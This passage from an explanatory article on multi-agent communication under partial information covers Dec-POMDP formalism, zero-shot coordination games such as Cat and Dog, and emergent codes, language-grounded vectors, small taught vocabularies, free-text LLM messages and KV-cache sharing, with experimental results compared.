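# Natural-language communication between independent agents with partial information, and coordination with people they have not met

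## The problem: hidden information, messages and unfamiliar partners

Research on communication under partial information studies teams whose members each see only part of the situation and do better if they tell one another what they see. It belongs to multi-agent artificial intelligence, the study of how several decision-makers (programs, robots, sometimes people) act in the same world. In much recent work, the members talk in a human language such as English, in the hope that partners they have never met, especially people, will understand them without having trained with them.

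*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze task for two agents run by large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT). Each agent gets a copy of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half the cells hidden behind question marks, and the two copies together contain the whole map. The agents may talk in any form they like for up to 50 turns, and they must agree on every move before making it. If one agent doesn't describe its cells, the other has to guess where the walls are.

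Agents can also misunderstand each other when both write correct English. In one exchange between two copies of the model Grok 3, the agent that spoke first gave positions as (row, column) without saying so. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same in either order, so nothing alerted its partner, which used (column, row). From then on, "(1,2)" meant one cell to one agent and a different cell to the other.

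### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP: the members share one reward, and each acts on its own observations. For two agents, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write it as

M = ⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩

Here S is the set of possible states of the world, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions open to each agent. P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂. R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the reward, a single number for the whole team. Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the sets of each agent's possible observations, and O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that they observe o₁ and o₂. T is the number of steps. In Goldman and Zilberstein's running example, two robots on a grid want to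 meet as soon as possible. The state is the pair of positions, each robot observes only its own coordinates, a move sometimes fails, and every step slightly reduces the team's reward.

A single observation is rarely enough to choose a good action, so an agent uses its action-observation history τᵢ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which records everything it has seen and done so far. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each history. Solving the problem means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. The general problem is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

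Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Belief Learning* that an agent cannot tell from a history alone how likely each state of the world is. It also needs to know its partner's policy, because the partner's past actions are evidence only to someone who knows why the partner takes them. For example, a robot that sees its partner switch on a lamp learns nothing from this unless it has some idea of when the partner switches lamps on.

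Goldman and Zilberstein add messages to the model by extending the tuple with an alphabet of messages Σ and a cost C_Σ for sending each one. At every step, an agent acts, observes, and then sends a message, which the other agent receives immediately. Silence counts as a null message and has zero cost. An agent's policy now also depends on the other agents' messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) writes this policy as πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, m₋ᵢ), where m₋ᵢ denotes the messages from all agents except i.

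Sending a message amounts to taking an extra action. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026), an agent takes a communication action after its ordinary one, and all the others receive an additional observation. Goldman and Zilberstein give an exact construction that turns a model with messages into one without them, for the case where the agents' observations together determine the state and the messages are those observations. They add one bit to the state of the world. While the bit is 1, each agent's "action" is to display its latest observation, its partner observes the display, nothing else in the world changes, and the bit flips back to 0.

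If two agents' observations together determine the state, and every message carries the same penalty, then no language is better than sending one's own observation. Once the agents have exchanged observations, they both know the state, and a shorter message would not reduce the penalty. When penalties differ between messages, this result no longer holds, and a robot may do better to send one coordinate or its distance from a landmark.

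Short messages have a price of their own, though. In an example from Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Alice sees two hidden values b₁ and b₃, Bob sees b₂, and each value is +1 or −1 with equal chance. They must choose action 1 or action 0, and the probability that action 1 is right is

0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃

Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1. The probability is then 0.45, so action 0 is the better choice. If Alice and Bob exchange only recommendations, Alice averages over what she cannot see and recommends 1. Bob's estimate drops to 0.55, but he still recommends 1. He would have recommended 1 whatever he saw, so Alice learns nothing and recommends 1 again. If Bob had sent his estimate of 0.55 instead, Alice could have worked out b₂ and reached 0.45. Across all settings of the three values, exchanging only recommendations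 leads the pair to the worse action a quarter of the time.

All of these results assume that the agents share a language and can exchange information freely while they plan, before the task starts. Goldman and Zilberstein state this explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for two rovers from one space agency, but it fails for agents that have never met.

### What "independent" means

This literature often uses "independent" in different senses that are easy to confuse. In the weakest sense, an agent is independent if it acts on its own information. Every agent in a Dec-POMDP is independent in this sense, even when the agents are copies of one program.

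An agent may also learn independently, treating the other agents as part of its environment and improving its policy from its own experience. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that because the others are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing, and training can oscillate or never settle. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason for letting agents exchange messages. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes centralised training for decentralised execution, which avoids the problem, as the most common family of methods. The agents train together, using a program that has access to everything, and afterwards each acts alone.

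Lastly, different developers may have built the agents. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, consider self-driving cars from several firms that meet in traffic every day. Davidson and colleagues expect people to rely increasingly on systems of language-model agents from different developers, with different information, tools and privileges. This case is demanding because nobody has had a chance to agree on what a signal means. Experimenters often imitate it by running one training program several times from different random starting points and pairing the resulting agents, which is convenient but leaves out whatever differs between real developers. A method's name is also a poor guide to how independent its agents are. In the 2021 paper, Hu and colleagues train with "independent Q-learning", but both players use the same network weights.

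### Conventions and first meetings

A convention is a shared rule for what a signal or action means, where another rule would have worked as well. Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use as a test, has many conventions. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and use a limited number of hints to tell one another about them. If a partner points to a card and says "green", the card is green. This meaning is grounded, which means that the state of the world guarantees it. If the two players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "play this", which a newcomer has no way of knowing.

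Agents pick up such rules during self-play, which means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it was trained with. The rules differ from one training run to the next, and the damage shows in cross-play, where the experimenter pairs agents that were trained or built separately. One self-play method, SAD, scores 23.97 out of 25 at Hanabi with its own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. To keep the measure fair, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, have each pair of agents i and j play both ways round and take the average:

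J(i, j) = ½ E[ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²) ]

The superscripts indicate which agent plays the first role and which plays the second, and J on the right is the expected total reward of that pairing.

Zero-shot coordination is working well with a new partner at the first meeting, with no joint training and no prior agreement on how to play. The 2020 paper frames it as a problem for several designers who must choose a general training method for all of them to use before they know which game their agents will play. Once they know the game, they cannot confer, so they may share a method but not a plan for that game.

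In their lever game, the best choice with a stranger is the lever with the smallest reward. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1.0 in training, but then fail with partners who settled on another. A stranger who picks among the nine at random can expect about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that stands out, so two careful strangers both pull it and get 0.9 every time.

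Ad hoc teamwork is closely related to zero-shot coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The newcomer may study its teammates and adapt during the task, whereas pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time for that. The teammates can also be anyone, while zero-shot coordination assumes partners who have prepared to meet strangers. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) adds that zero-shot coordination assumes everyone has the same reward function, whereas an ad hoc teammate has no specific knowledge of its teammates' goals. A person working with an unfamiliar program probably falls somewhere between these definitions. People adapt quickly, but few have prepared for such an encounter.

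### Cat and Dog

The harm caused by a missing convention is easiest to see in a game that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, now usually called Cat and Dog. A wall separates Alice from Bob. Alice's side has either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and only she can see which. She moves once, and then Bob moves once unless her move ended the game. They share every reward.

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Joint reward |
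|---|---|---|
| Stop the game | None | 1 |
| Remove the wall (costs 5) | Name the animal he now sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Turn the light on, or leave it off (free) | Guess right | 10 |
| Turn the light on, or leave it off (free) | Guess wrong | −10 |
| Turn the light on, or leave it off (free) | Stop | 0.5 |

The light is cheap talk, meaning that using it doesn't reduce the score or commit either player to an action. If both players take "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog, they earn a perfect score of 10 every time. The opposite rule works equally well, so a player can't know which rule an unfamiliar partner will use.

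Let p be the chance that Alice and Bob read the light alike. If Alice signals and Bob guesses, they can expect

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall gives a certain reward of 5. Signalling is better only if 20p − 10 > 5, which means p must be above 0.75. If two strangers each choose one of the two rules by tossing a coin, p is 0.5 and their expected reward is 0, which is worse than stopping. If Bob understood this, he would take 0.5 instead of guessing, but that is still less than the 1 they would have received if Alice had stopped at the outset. If removing the wall reduced the reward by c instead of 5, signalling would be better only if p were above 1 − c/20. For c = 1, that threshold is 0.95.

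Hu and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play and tested every pairing. Pairs scored +10 when their two training runs had landed on the same rule and −10 when they had not, in about equal numbers. Agents trained with the researchers' own method, which keeps a player from inferring anything from a partner's past behaviour beyond what the world itself reveals, removed the wall and earned 5 with every partner. That is the best score possible here without a shared convention, and half of what a pair with one would get.

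### The argument for human language

Suppose Alice could send Bob the word "cat". The word is as arbitrary a signal as the light, since nothing in it resembles a cat. But if Bob knows English, he and Alice already shared a rule for interpreting it before they met. With p at 0.98, the expected reward is 9.6, and no one has given up any reward to take down a wall.

The main argument for using human language is that it provides a large stock of conventions that both agents already share with each other and with people. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that natural language lets independent agents share information when each sees only part of the world, and "allows zero-shot coordination with humans". They treat this as a premise, and their experiments measure how well trained agents do against pretrained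 and adaptive machine opponents in a game of hidden roles.

Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude shared labels from the problem in their 2020 paper, so agents that share English face a different problem. They contrast their setting with the well-known puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet. People can solve that puzzle because some places stand out to everyone who knows the city, and English gives agents many similar cues. The difference matters little in practice, since agents that work with people will have shared labels anyway.

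The more serious alternative to natural language is a fixed protocol, a message format that all developers adopt in advance. Davidson and colleagues doubt that a protocol would be enough on its own. No one can specify a format in advance for every situation agents will meet, or force other parties' agents to use it.

The argument for language holds only where the words fit the situation. English fixes the meaning of "cat" very well but hardly settles which maze cell "(1,2)" refers to, so there the Grok agents had a signal with no agreed meaning, like the light bulb. An agent that notices the problem can easily fix it by explaining its coordinates, as OpenAI's o3 model did at the start of its maze dialogues. Even a message that is understood may not be worth acting on. When Shi and colleagues had language models state probabilities in words and numbers, the partner often did no better than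 with a bare recommendation until a correction brought the stated probabilities into line with how often the predictions came true. A high p means that the partner is likely to understand the message, but the arithmetic of Cat and Dog also assumes that the message is accurate.

### From invented codes to language models

At first, designers addressed the problem by writing the communication code themselves. KQML, a standard from the 1990s, specified what messages software agents could exchange. In the 2010s, researchers turned to emergent communication, in which agents invent a code during training because it raises their reward. The symbols start with no meaning and acquire one only through play. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) trace this work in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*.

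An early test was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes him to a room that contains only a light bulb, which he may switch on or off. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited the room, and die if the announcement is wrong. They may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot speak afterwards. Zaiem and Bennequin report that two learning methods both reached the best possible score with three prisoners and usually about 90% of it with four. The bulb is the same device as in Cat and Dog. The riddle is solvable because the prisoners can meet beforehand, and training the agents together, with shared network weights, amounts to such a meeting.

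Codes of this kind often worked, but people often could not read them. In one experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the agents' word for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, which was one of the more orderly results. Work on Hanabi and the lever game around 2020 showed that separately trained agents could not follow one another either.

Language models have already learned the conventions. An earlier program, Cicero, learned to negotiate in the board game Diplomacy from a large number of human games, but most tasks have no such record. Sarkar and colleagues instead start from a general language model and use it as the policy. Observations, actions and everything the players have said to one another form one long string of text, the agent's history τᵢ, which the model continues. Hayler and colleagues skip training for the task and give the model a written description of the game. They test several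 leading models this way on Cat and Dog, where players can't use words and the only free signal is a light. The models use the light anyway, and pairs of different models score well below the 5 that removing the wall would have guaranteed.

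## Choosing what the agents speak: invented codes, aligned vectors or human words

A message between two agents can be a single bit, a list of numbers, a word, a paragraph, or a copy of part of one agent's memory. The choice affects how well a team does its task and largely determines who else can join. Agents that learn a code from reward alone have no incentive to make it understandable to outsiders. Writing in English lets agents communicate with any partner who reads it, but every word takes time and computation. Researchers have also tried compromises, either making an invented code more like human language or teaching agents a handful of human words.

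### Codes learned from reward alone

The simplest way to get a code is to treat sending a message as one more action and let the agents learn by trial and error which messages lead to reward. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduces such a method, RIAL, and explains why it struggles. A useful message brings no reward unless the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, training discourages the sender from sending that message again. The agents have to discover good sending and good listening at the same time, and random exploration rarely produces both.

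Their better method, DIAL, connects the agents' networks during training. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, in which the training program calculates how a small change to each number inside the network would change the error, then adjusts the numbers to reduce it. In DIAL, the sender's output m, a real number, feeds directly into the receiver's network, so backpropagation can continue from the receiver's error through the message into the sender. This shows which way to change the message, whereas reward alone shows only that it worked badly.

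The task itself allows only discrete messages, so DIAL handles m differently in training and in use:

training: message = logistic(m + noise)

use: message = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

The logistic function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the noise blurs small differences, the sender does best when it pushes m far from zero, where rounding to 0 or 1 loses little. Foerster and colleagues, whose tests included the riddle of the prisoners and the light bulb, found that noise with a standard deviation of 2 was essential for good performance.

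Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, use continuous messages throughout. In their model, CommNet, each agent keeps a hidden state h, a list of numbers that summarises what it has observed so far. As *When to Communicate* (2026) sets it out, agent j in a team of J receives the average of its teammates' hidden states:

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ hₖ, summed over all k ≠ j

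Every CommNet agent broadcasts to everyone at every step. This works poorly when interests conflict, because an agent that tells a rival what it sees can reduce its own reward. IC3Net, from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), adds a gate, a small network that decides at each step whether the agent transmits. Backpropagation trains the content of the messages, while the gate, whose output is yes or no, learns from reward. In a competitive hunting game, predators learned to go silent once they had reached the prey. *When to Communicate* criticises such a gate as a black box that behaves erratically during training.

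Lazaridou and Baroni observe that a continuous channel turns the whole team into one large network. This helps to explain why these codes train well but work poorly between agents that were not trained together. Backpropagation fits the parts of one network to each other, so there is little reason to expect half of one network to work when joined to half of another.

### What the symbols mean

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used a referential game to study what kind of meaning an invented code acquires. Two networks, a sender and a receiver, both see two photographs, drawn from a set showing 463 kinds of object, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender transmits one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and both networks earn a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the target. They share no weights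 and get no other feedback.

After 50,000 training games, every pair succeeded at least 99% of the time, but this was little evidence of what their symbols meant. One sender design used only two symbols, however many were available, and these corresponded roughly to living and non-living things. Another design, which compared the two images feature by feature, used up to 58 symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped objects by the symbol the sender used for them and checked the groups against 20 human categories, such as weapons and mammals. At best, 46% of objects belonged to the majority category of their group, compared with about 19% if symbols had been assigned at random. The code had some structure that a person would recognise, but hardly enough for them to read it.

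Lazaridou and colleagues then alternated the game with a labelling task, in which the sender learned the conventional names of 100 kinds of object. The pairs still reached full coordination, and the agreement with human categories rose to 70%. The sender used exactly the right name for 47% of the targets it had learned to name, compared with 1% by chance.

The labels also helped people understand the sender's words for other pictures. In an online survey, people saw a word from the sender and two images, most of which showed nothing that the 100 words named directly. They picked the right image 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. All ten people who saw the word "dolphin" matched it to a stretch of sea. A modest amount of labelled data therefore made the code partly usable by people without reducing the agents' reward, at least in a game with two pictures and one-word messages.

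### Vectors pulled towards language

LangGround applies a similar idea to agents that move around and act. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) first had teams of GPT-4 agents play each task through a text interface and recorded what they wrote in each situation, which gave between 1,893 and 2,550 examples per task. An embedding model then turned each recorded sentence into a vector of 256 numbers, placing sentences with similar meanings close together.

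They then trained much smaller networks, built like IC3Net, whose messages are also vectors of 256 numbers. The training minimises

L = L_RL + λ · Σₜ Σᵢ [1 − cos(cᵢₜ, D(oᵢₜ, aᵢₜ))]

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and cᵢₜ is the message that agent i sends at time t. D(oᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) is the embedding of what a GPT-4 agent wrote when it had the same observation and took the same action. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, so the bracketed term shrinks as the message's direction approaches that of the embedding. The weight λ was 1 in the hunting tasks and 10 in search and rescue. If λ is too large, the agents don't learn the task properly, and if it is too small, their messages don't align with language.

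A partner that reads English can't use a message made of 256 numbers, so the system finds the recorded sentence whose embedding is closest to the message and sends that instead. When the partner sends a sentence, the system embeds it and passes the vector to the trained agents.

The lookup always returns a fluent sentence, even when the match is poor. In one test, Li and colleagues withheld four prey positions from training and then examined the messages about them. For prey at (1,1), their example message was "Moving up to converge on prey location at (1,0) for capture", which names the neighbouring cell. The similarity score for this position was 0.81, about the same as for the three positions where the sentence named the right cell. The recorded examples also need to cover most possible situations. On a larger grid, similarity in situations without examples was 0.67 when the examples covered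 75% of states and 0.19 when they covered 25%.

In the two hunting tasks, three predators on a 5 × 5 grid must all reach a stationary prey within 20 steps. The predators see the adjacent cells in one task and only the cell they stand on in the other. In search and rescue, three agents with different wire cutters must find and defuse five bombs. When LangGround agents worked only with each other, they did about as well as agents using the best unaligned codes in the hunts, and better than agents using any of those codes in search and rescue. The more important test paired two trained agents with one GPT-4 agent they had never met. The table gives the average number of steps, where fewer is better, and the standard deviation.

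| Team | Hunt, adjacent cells visible | Hunt, own cell only | Search and rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 LangGround + GPT-4 | 8.5 ± 5.8 | 15.5 ± 4.8 | 23.2 ± 10.6 |
| 2 with an unaligned code + GPT-4 | 10.3 ± 6.5 | 17.5 ± 4.6 | 20.3 ± 9.1 |
| 2 without communication + GPT-4 | 10.6 ± 5.7 | 20.0 ± 0.0 | 32.4 ± 13.5 |
| 3 LangGround | 4.3 ± 1.2 | 10.9 ± 4.5 | 22.0 ± 4.2 |
| 3 GPT-4 | 6.8 ± 5.2 | 11.6 ± 5.3 | 15.9 ± 3.4 |

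These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each mixed team played only 24 episodes and the spreads are large. In the easier hunt, LangGround's lead of 1.8 steps over the unaligned code has a standard error of about 1.8 steps, so it could easily be chance. The comparison with silent agents is clearer, especially in the harder hunt, where the silent team used all 20 steps every time. But two LangGround agents can also talk to each other, which alone would give them an advantage over a silent pair. The unaligned code is therefore the better baseline for judging whether a stranger understood anything. Compared with that code, LangGround was slightly ahead in both hunts and slightly behind in search and rescue.

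The test partner was also not very unfamiliar, because Li and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 to play it and to write the training examples. They describe this partner as a stand-in for people, whom they lacked the time and resources to test.

### A few human words

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) have their agents communicate with a very small vocabulary of human words. In the hunting tasks, their method, LAMARL, uses only six: "Prey", "North", "South", "East", "West" and "Center". A hand-written set of rules, which they call the oracle, turns any observation into the correct description, so it can supply as many training examples as the agents need.

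Each agent learns to act, write and read at once. For acting, LAMARL uses a standard reinforcement learning method. For writing, it uses a captioning loss, which rewards the network for predicting the oracle's description word by word from the observation o:

L_capt = − Σₖ log p(tₖ | o, t₀, …, tₖ₋₁)

Here tₖ is the k-th word of the description. For reading, it uses a contrastive loss. One network turns the team's observations into a vector, and another turns the descriptions into vectors. Training raises the cosine similarity of two vectors when they belong to the same situation and lowers it when they don't. The losses differ greatly in size, so the training program divides each by its value in the previous round to keep any one from dominating.

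Toquebiau and colleagues compared LAMARL with four alternatives, running each seven times on five tasks:

- hunting on a grid
- hunting in continuous space
- foraging for resources that take one to three agents to collect
- finding two landmarks of the same colour
- reaching a landmark that only the partner can identify

LAMARL finished ahead in all five and learned faster in three. Its messages averaged 1.19 words, while the invented codes used two or four decimal numbers. With a vocabulary of six, a word carries fewer than three bits, whereas computers usually store a decimal number in 32.

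Part of the gain came from learning the language itself. In an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, agents that learned the language but never exchanged messages did better than silent agents that had not learned it. Language training also helped when the oracle wrote all the messages. Learning to describe a scene apparently taught the agents to notice what mattered in it. Sending the complete raw observation worked less well than any version that communicated in words.

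The drawback is that LAMARL depends on an oracle, so someone has to decide before training what is worth saying in each task and write rules that put it into words. The agents have no words for anything that person did not foresee. The oracle also gives LAMARL a head start over agents that must discover for themselves what is worth saying.

In the mixed-team test, a form of cross-play, Toquebiau and colleagues assembled groups of four predators, ranging from four that had trained together to four from separate training runs, and ran each combination for 25,000 episodes. LAMARL had the highest success rate at every level of mixing, and its rate fell only moderately as teams became more mixed. Teams with invented codes declined clearly more. Silent teams also declined slightly, so separately trained agents probably differ in how they move as well. All the LAMARL agents, including those from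 separate runs, had learned from the same oracle. In a separate check, agents mostly reacted sensibly when the experimenters typed in a direction.

### Why the two LangGround results disagree

Toquebiau and colleagues included their own version of LangGround in the mixed-team test. Its performance fell about as much in mixed teams as that of codes with no tie to language, whereas Li and colleagues had reported an advantage for LangGround with unseen partners. The experiments differ enough that both results can be right.

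| | Original LangGround | LAMARL's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 256 numbers | 4 numbers |
| Source of the language vectors | OpenAI's embedding model | A small encoder trained for the experiment |
| Unfamiliar partner | GPT-4 | Agents from other training runs |
| What the partner receives | An English sentence found by lookup | The raw vector |
| Measure | Steps to finish, 24 episodes | Success rate, 25,000 episodes |

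The missing lookup probably matters most. The reward pulls each run's messages away from their language targets, and nothing makes separate runs drift in the same direction. A lookup still converts a slightly drifted message into the intended sentence, but an agent that receives the raw vector also receives the drift. Four numbers also leave less room than 256 to keep different meanings apart.

If this explanation is right, aligning vectors with language doesn't make them interchangeable between teams, and much of the compatibility comes from converting them into words. The advantage in the original experiment was also small, so there may be little to explain. Testing separately trained LangGround agents with full-size vectors, with and without the lookup, would show which account is correct.

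### Free text from language models

A language model can communicate without training for the task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the GPT-4 teams received the rules and a general instruction to cooperate, but no advice on what to say to each other. They were slower than trained LangGround agents in the hunts but clearly faster in search and rescue, taking 15.9 steps against LangGround's 22.0. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models.

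Free text may suit search and rescue better because agents need to share more than observations. For example, one GPT-4 agent asked a teammate to defuse a particular bomb with the red tool. LAMARL's vocabulary cannot express a request, and LangGround can send one only if its records already contain a suitable sentence.

A free-text message can be clear and still be false, though. In another exchange, an agent told its team that it was moving to Room 5 to help with a bomb, but it was in Room 3, and no hallway connects the two rooms.

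Text is also slow, because a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed two small models answering exam questions together. The exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, of which the first model spent 1,312 writing its 80-token message. They add that converting a model's rich internal representation into words can lose information or introduce ambiguity.

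### Passing internal states between language models

To avoid these drawbacks, researchers have tried letting language models exchange their internal states directly. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists exchanges of hidden states, the key-value cache, and blends of word embeddings. The cache is a model's working memory of what it has read. For every token, each layer stores key vectors, which determine when later words will draw on that token, and value vectors, which hold the information they will use. A model that receives another's cache can, in principle, continue as if it had read the same text.

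Copies of one model can easily share their caches. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) place the sender's cache in front of the receiver's own, with no extra training. Compared with teams that exchange text, they report 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast. Accuracy was only 2.8% higher than with text, on average, across nine benchmarks when the agents worked one after another. Different models store information differently, so their caches need translating. Fu and colleagues train a small network to merge one model's cache into another's. This gave accuracy 3% to 5% higher than text and ran 2.5 times as fast, but both models saw the question in their tests.

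Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *See What I See, Know What I Think* that how much of a model's cache another model needs depends on what the receiver has already seen. They had one copy of Qwen3-4B pass its cache to another and deleted most of it on the way. The full cache holds 288 pairs of key and value vectors for every token. When the receiver could also see the question, 10 of those pairs were enough for 88.3% accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, against 91.7% with all of them. When only the sender had seen the question, accuracy was still low with 150 pairs, so a receiver that is missing the facts needs nearly the whole cache.

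They therefore built an adapter that translates the entire cache. It first removes the sender's marks of word position from the keys. For each layer of the receiver, it then takes the sender's layer at a similar relative depth and passes the keys and values through small networks, with a learned weight for each group. Finally, it adds the receiver's own position marks, and the receiver writes its answer from the result. Training begins with 30,000 steps in which both models read the same text and the adapter learns to reproduce the receiver's own cache, by minimising

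L_rec = Σ ( ‖K̃ − K‖² + ‖Ṽ − V‖² )

K and V are the keys and values the receiver would have computed itself, and K̃ and Ṽ are the adapter's versions. Another 2,000 steps train the adapter to help the receiver produce correct answers, sometimes with the question hidden from it.

Across six pairings of Qwen3 models, receivers that never saw the question solved 82% to 91% of the school mathematics problems when given the translated cache, and 19% to 57% when given a text message. Much of this gap must come from what the messages left out. Chen and colleagues distinguish a summary that drops details from forwarding the source word for word, and a sender that copied out the question would have lost none of its details.

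A harder test is closer to a real team with hidden information. Two agents each read a document without knowing what the question would be, and a third later answered a question that needed both. In one pairing, the third agent gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time from the two caches and 24% from text, even though the text version included the full documents. A single model given all the documents scored 36%. The facts were available in every version, so the higher score with caches can't be due to their containing more facts. The adapter had been trained on this task, which probably explains part of the difference.

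Higher scores don't prove that any information passed between the models. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether it had by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong example. When only the sender knew the answer, Zou and colleagues' method passed it on almost perfectly. The Qwen3-8B receiver scored 100% with the right cache and about 24% with one that held irrelevant facts. On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, swapping in the wrong cache made almost no difference to the Qwen3 models' scores. On medical exam questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 percentage points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver needed a well-formed cache but it hardly mattered which one. With the released version of Fu and colleagues' method, Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer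 of private facts.

The audit also shows a drawback of messages that people can't read. When receivers were given another example's cache, they gave that example's answer about 64% of the time. A person could have spotted the mix-up by reading a text exchange, but a cache leaves no transcript.

Compatibility is just as serious a limit. Chen and colleagues must train a new adapter for every pair of models, and caches take up far more memory than text. Their adapter from a Mistral model to a Qwen model beat text on the kinds of task it had trained on, but with the question hidden it did worse than text on the three other benchmarks. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the two caches directly, without an adapter. This works only if the caches have the same dimensions, and the experiments cover only models that split text into tokens the same way. Two companies whose agents met for the first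 time would have to give each other access to their models before the agents could exchange caches, and a person could not take part.

### Comparing the options

An invented code or a shared cache may be the best choice for a fixed team of machines, because nobody else has to understand it. The evidence favours human words if the team will meet strangers. A small vocabulary uses few resources and is easy to check when a designer can list in advance what the agents will need to say. Free text is the only option here that also handles situations the designer did not foresee.

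| Option | Task reward | Bandwidth | Data needed | Use by strangers | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes learned from reward (DIAL, CommNet, IC3Net) | High within the trained team; similar codes trailed LAMARL on five tasks | From one bit to a vector | None beyond play | Poor; similar codes lost clearly when teams mixed | Low |
| Aligned vectors (LangGround) | Equal to or better than unaligned codes; behind LAMARL in the rerun | 256 numbers; 4 in the rerun | About 1,900 to 2,550 example messages per task | Small, uncertain gains with GPT-4; large losses in the rerun's mixed teams | A stored sentence, sometimes the wrong one |
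| Small taught vocabulary (LAMARL) | Best of the methods compared on five tasks | 1.19 words on average | Hand-written rules for each task | Best in mixed teams, all taught by the same rules | High, within a few words |
| Free text | GPT-4 beat trained agents in search and rescue, not in the hunts | Whole sentences | None for the task, given a pretrained model | Open to anyone who reads the language | High |
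| Internal states | Often above text; part of the gain may not come from the content | Hundreds of vectors per token | None between copies; otherwise an adapter for most pairs | Only with access to both models' internals | None |

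## Training agents to listen and to speak

A pretrained language model can already use English, but it has had little training in working out which of its observations a teammate needs, or how far to adjust its beliefs when a teammate speaks. Researchers usually teach both skills by reinforcement learning, in which the agents play many games and the training program makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. The simplest reward, 1 for winning and 0 for losing, teaches agents little about talking when used alone.

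### Why a reward for winning is not enough

RIAL, the trial-and-error method that Foerster and colleagues tried first, struggled because a speaker gains nothing until a listener understands it, and a listener gains nothing until the speaker says something useful. Agents can get stuck with the speaker sending random symbols and the listener ignoring them.

A slightly informative signal that arises by chance often isn't enough to break this deadlock, as Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) explain in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In Cat and Dog, suppose Alice happens to turn the light on for 51% of cats and leave it off for 51% of dogs. If Bob guesses by the light, he can expect 10 × 0.51 − 10 × 0.49 = 0.2. He gets 0.5 by stopping, so he should ignore the light, and Alice gains nothing from her first step towards a code. Bob has a reason to use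 the light only once it is right more than 52.5% of the time. Many training methods also add a bonus for random behaviour so that agents explore, and this pushes the speaker back towards random symbols.

Eccles and colleagues demonstrated the deadlock with two networks that each saw one handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and both networks earned a reward of 1 if the listener then named the sum of the digits. In 50 training runs with no other reward, no pair learned to communicate. The pairs finished with an average reward of 0.1, which a listener can earn by guessing.

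The remedy was to give each agent a reason to use the channel before its partner did. The speaker's extra loss is

L_signal = −E[ λ·H(m) − (H(m | x) − H_target)² ]

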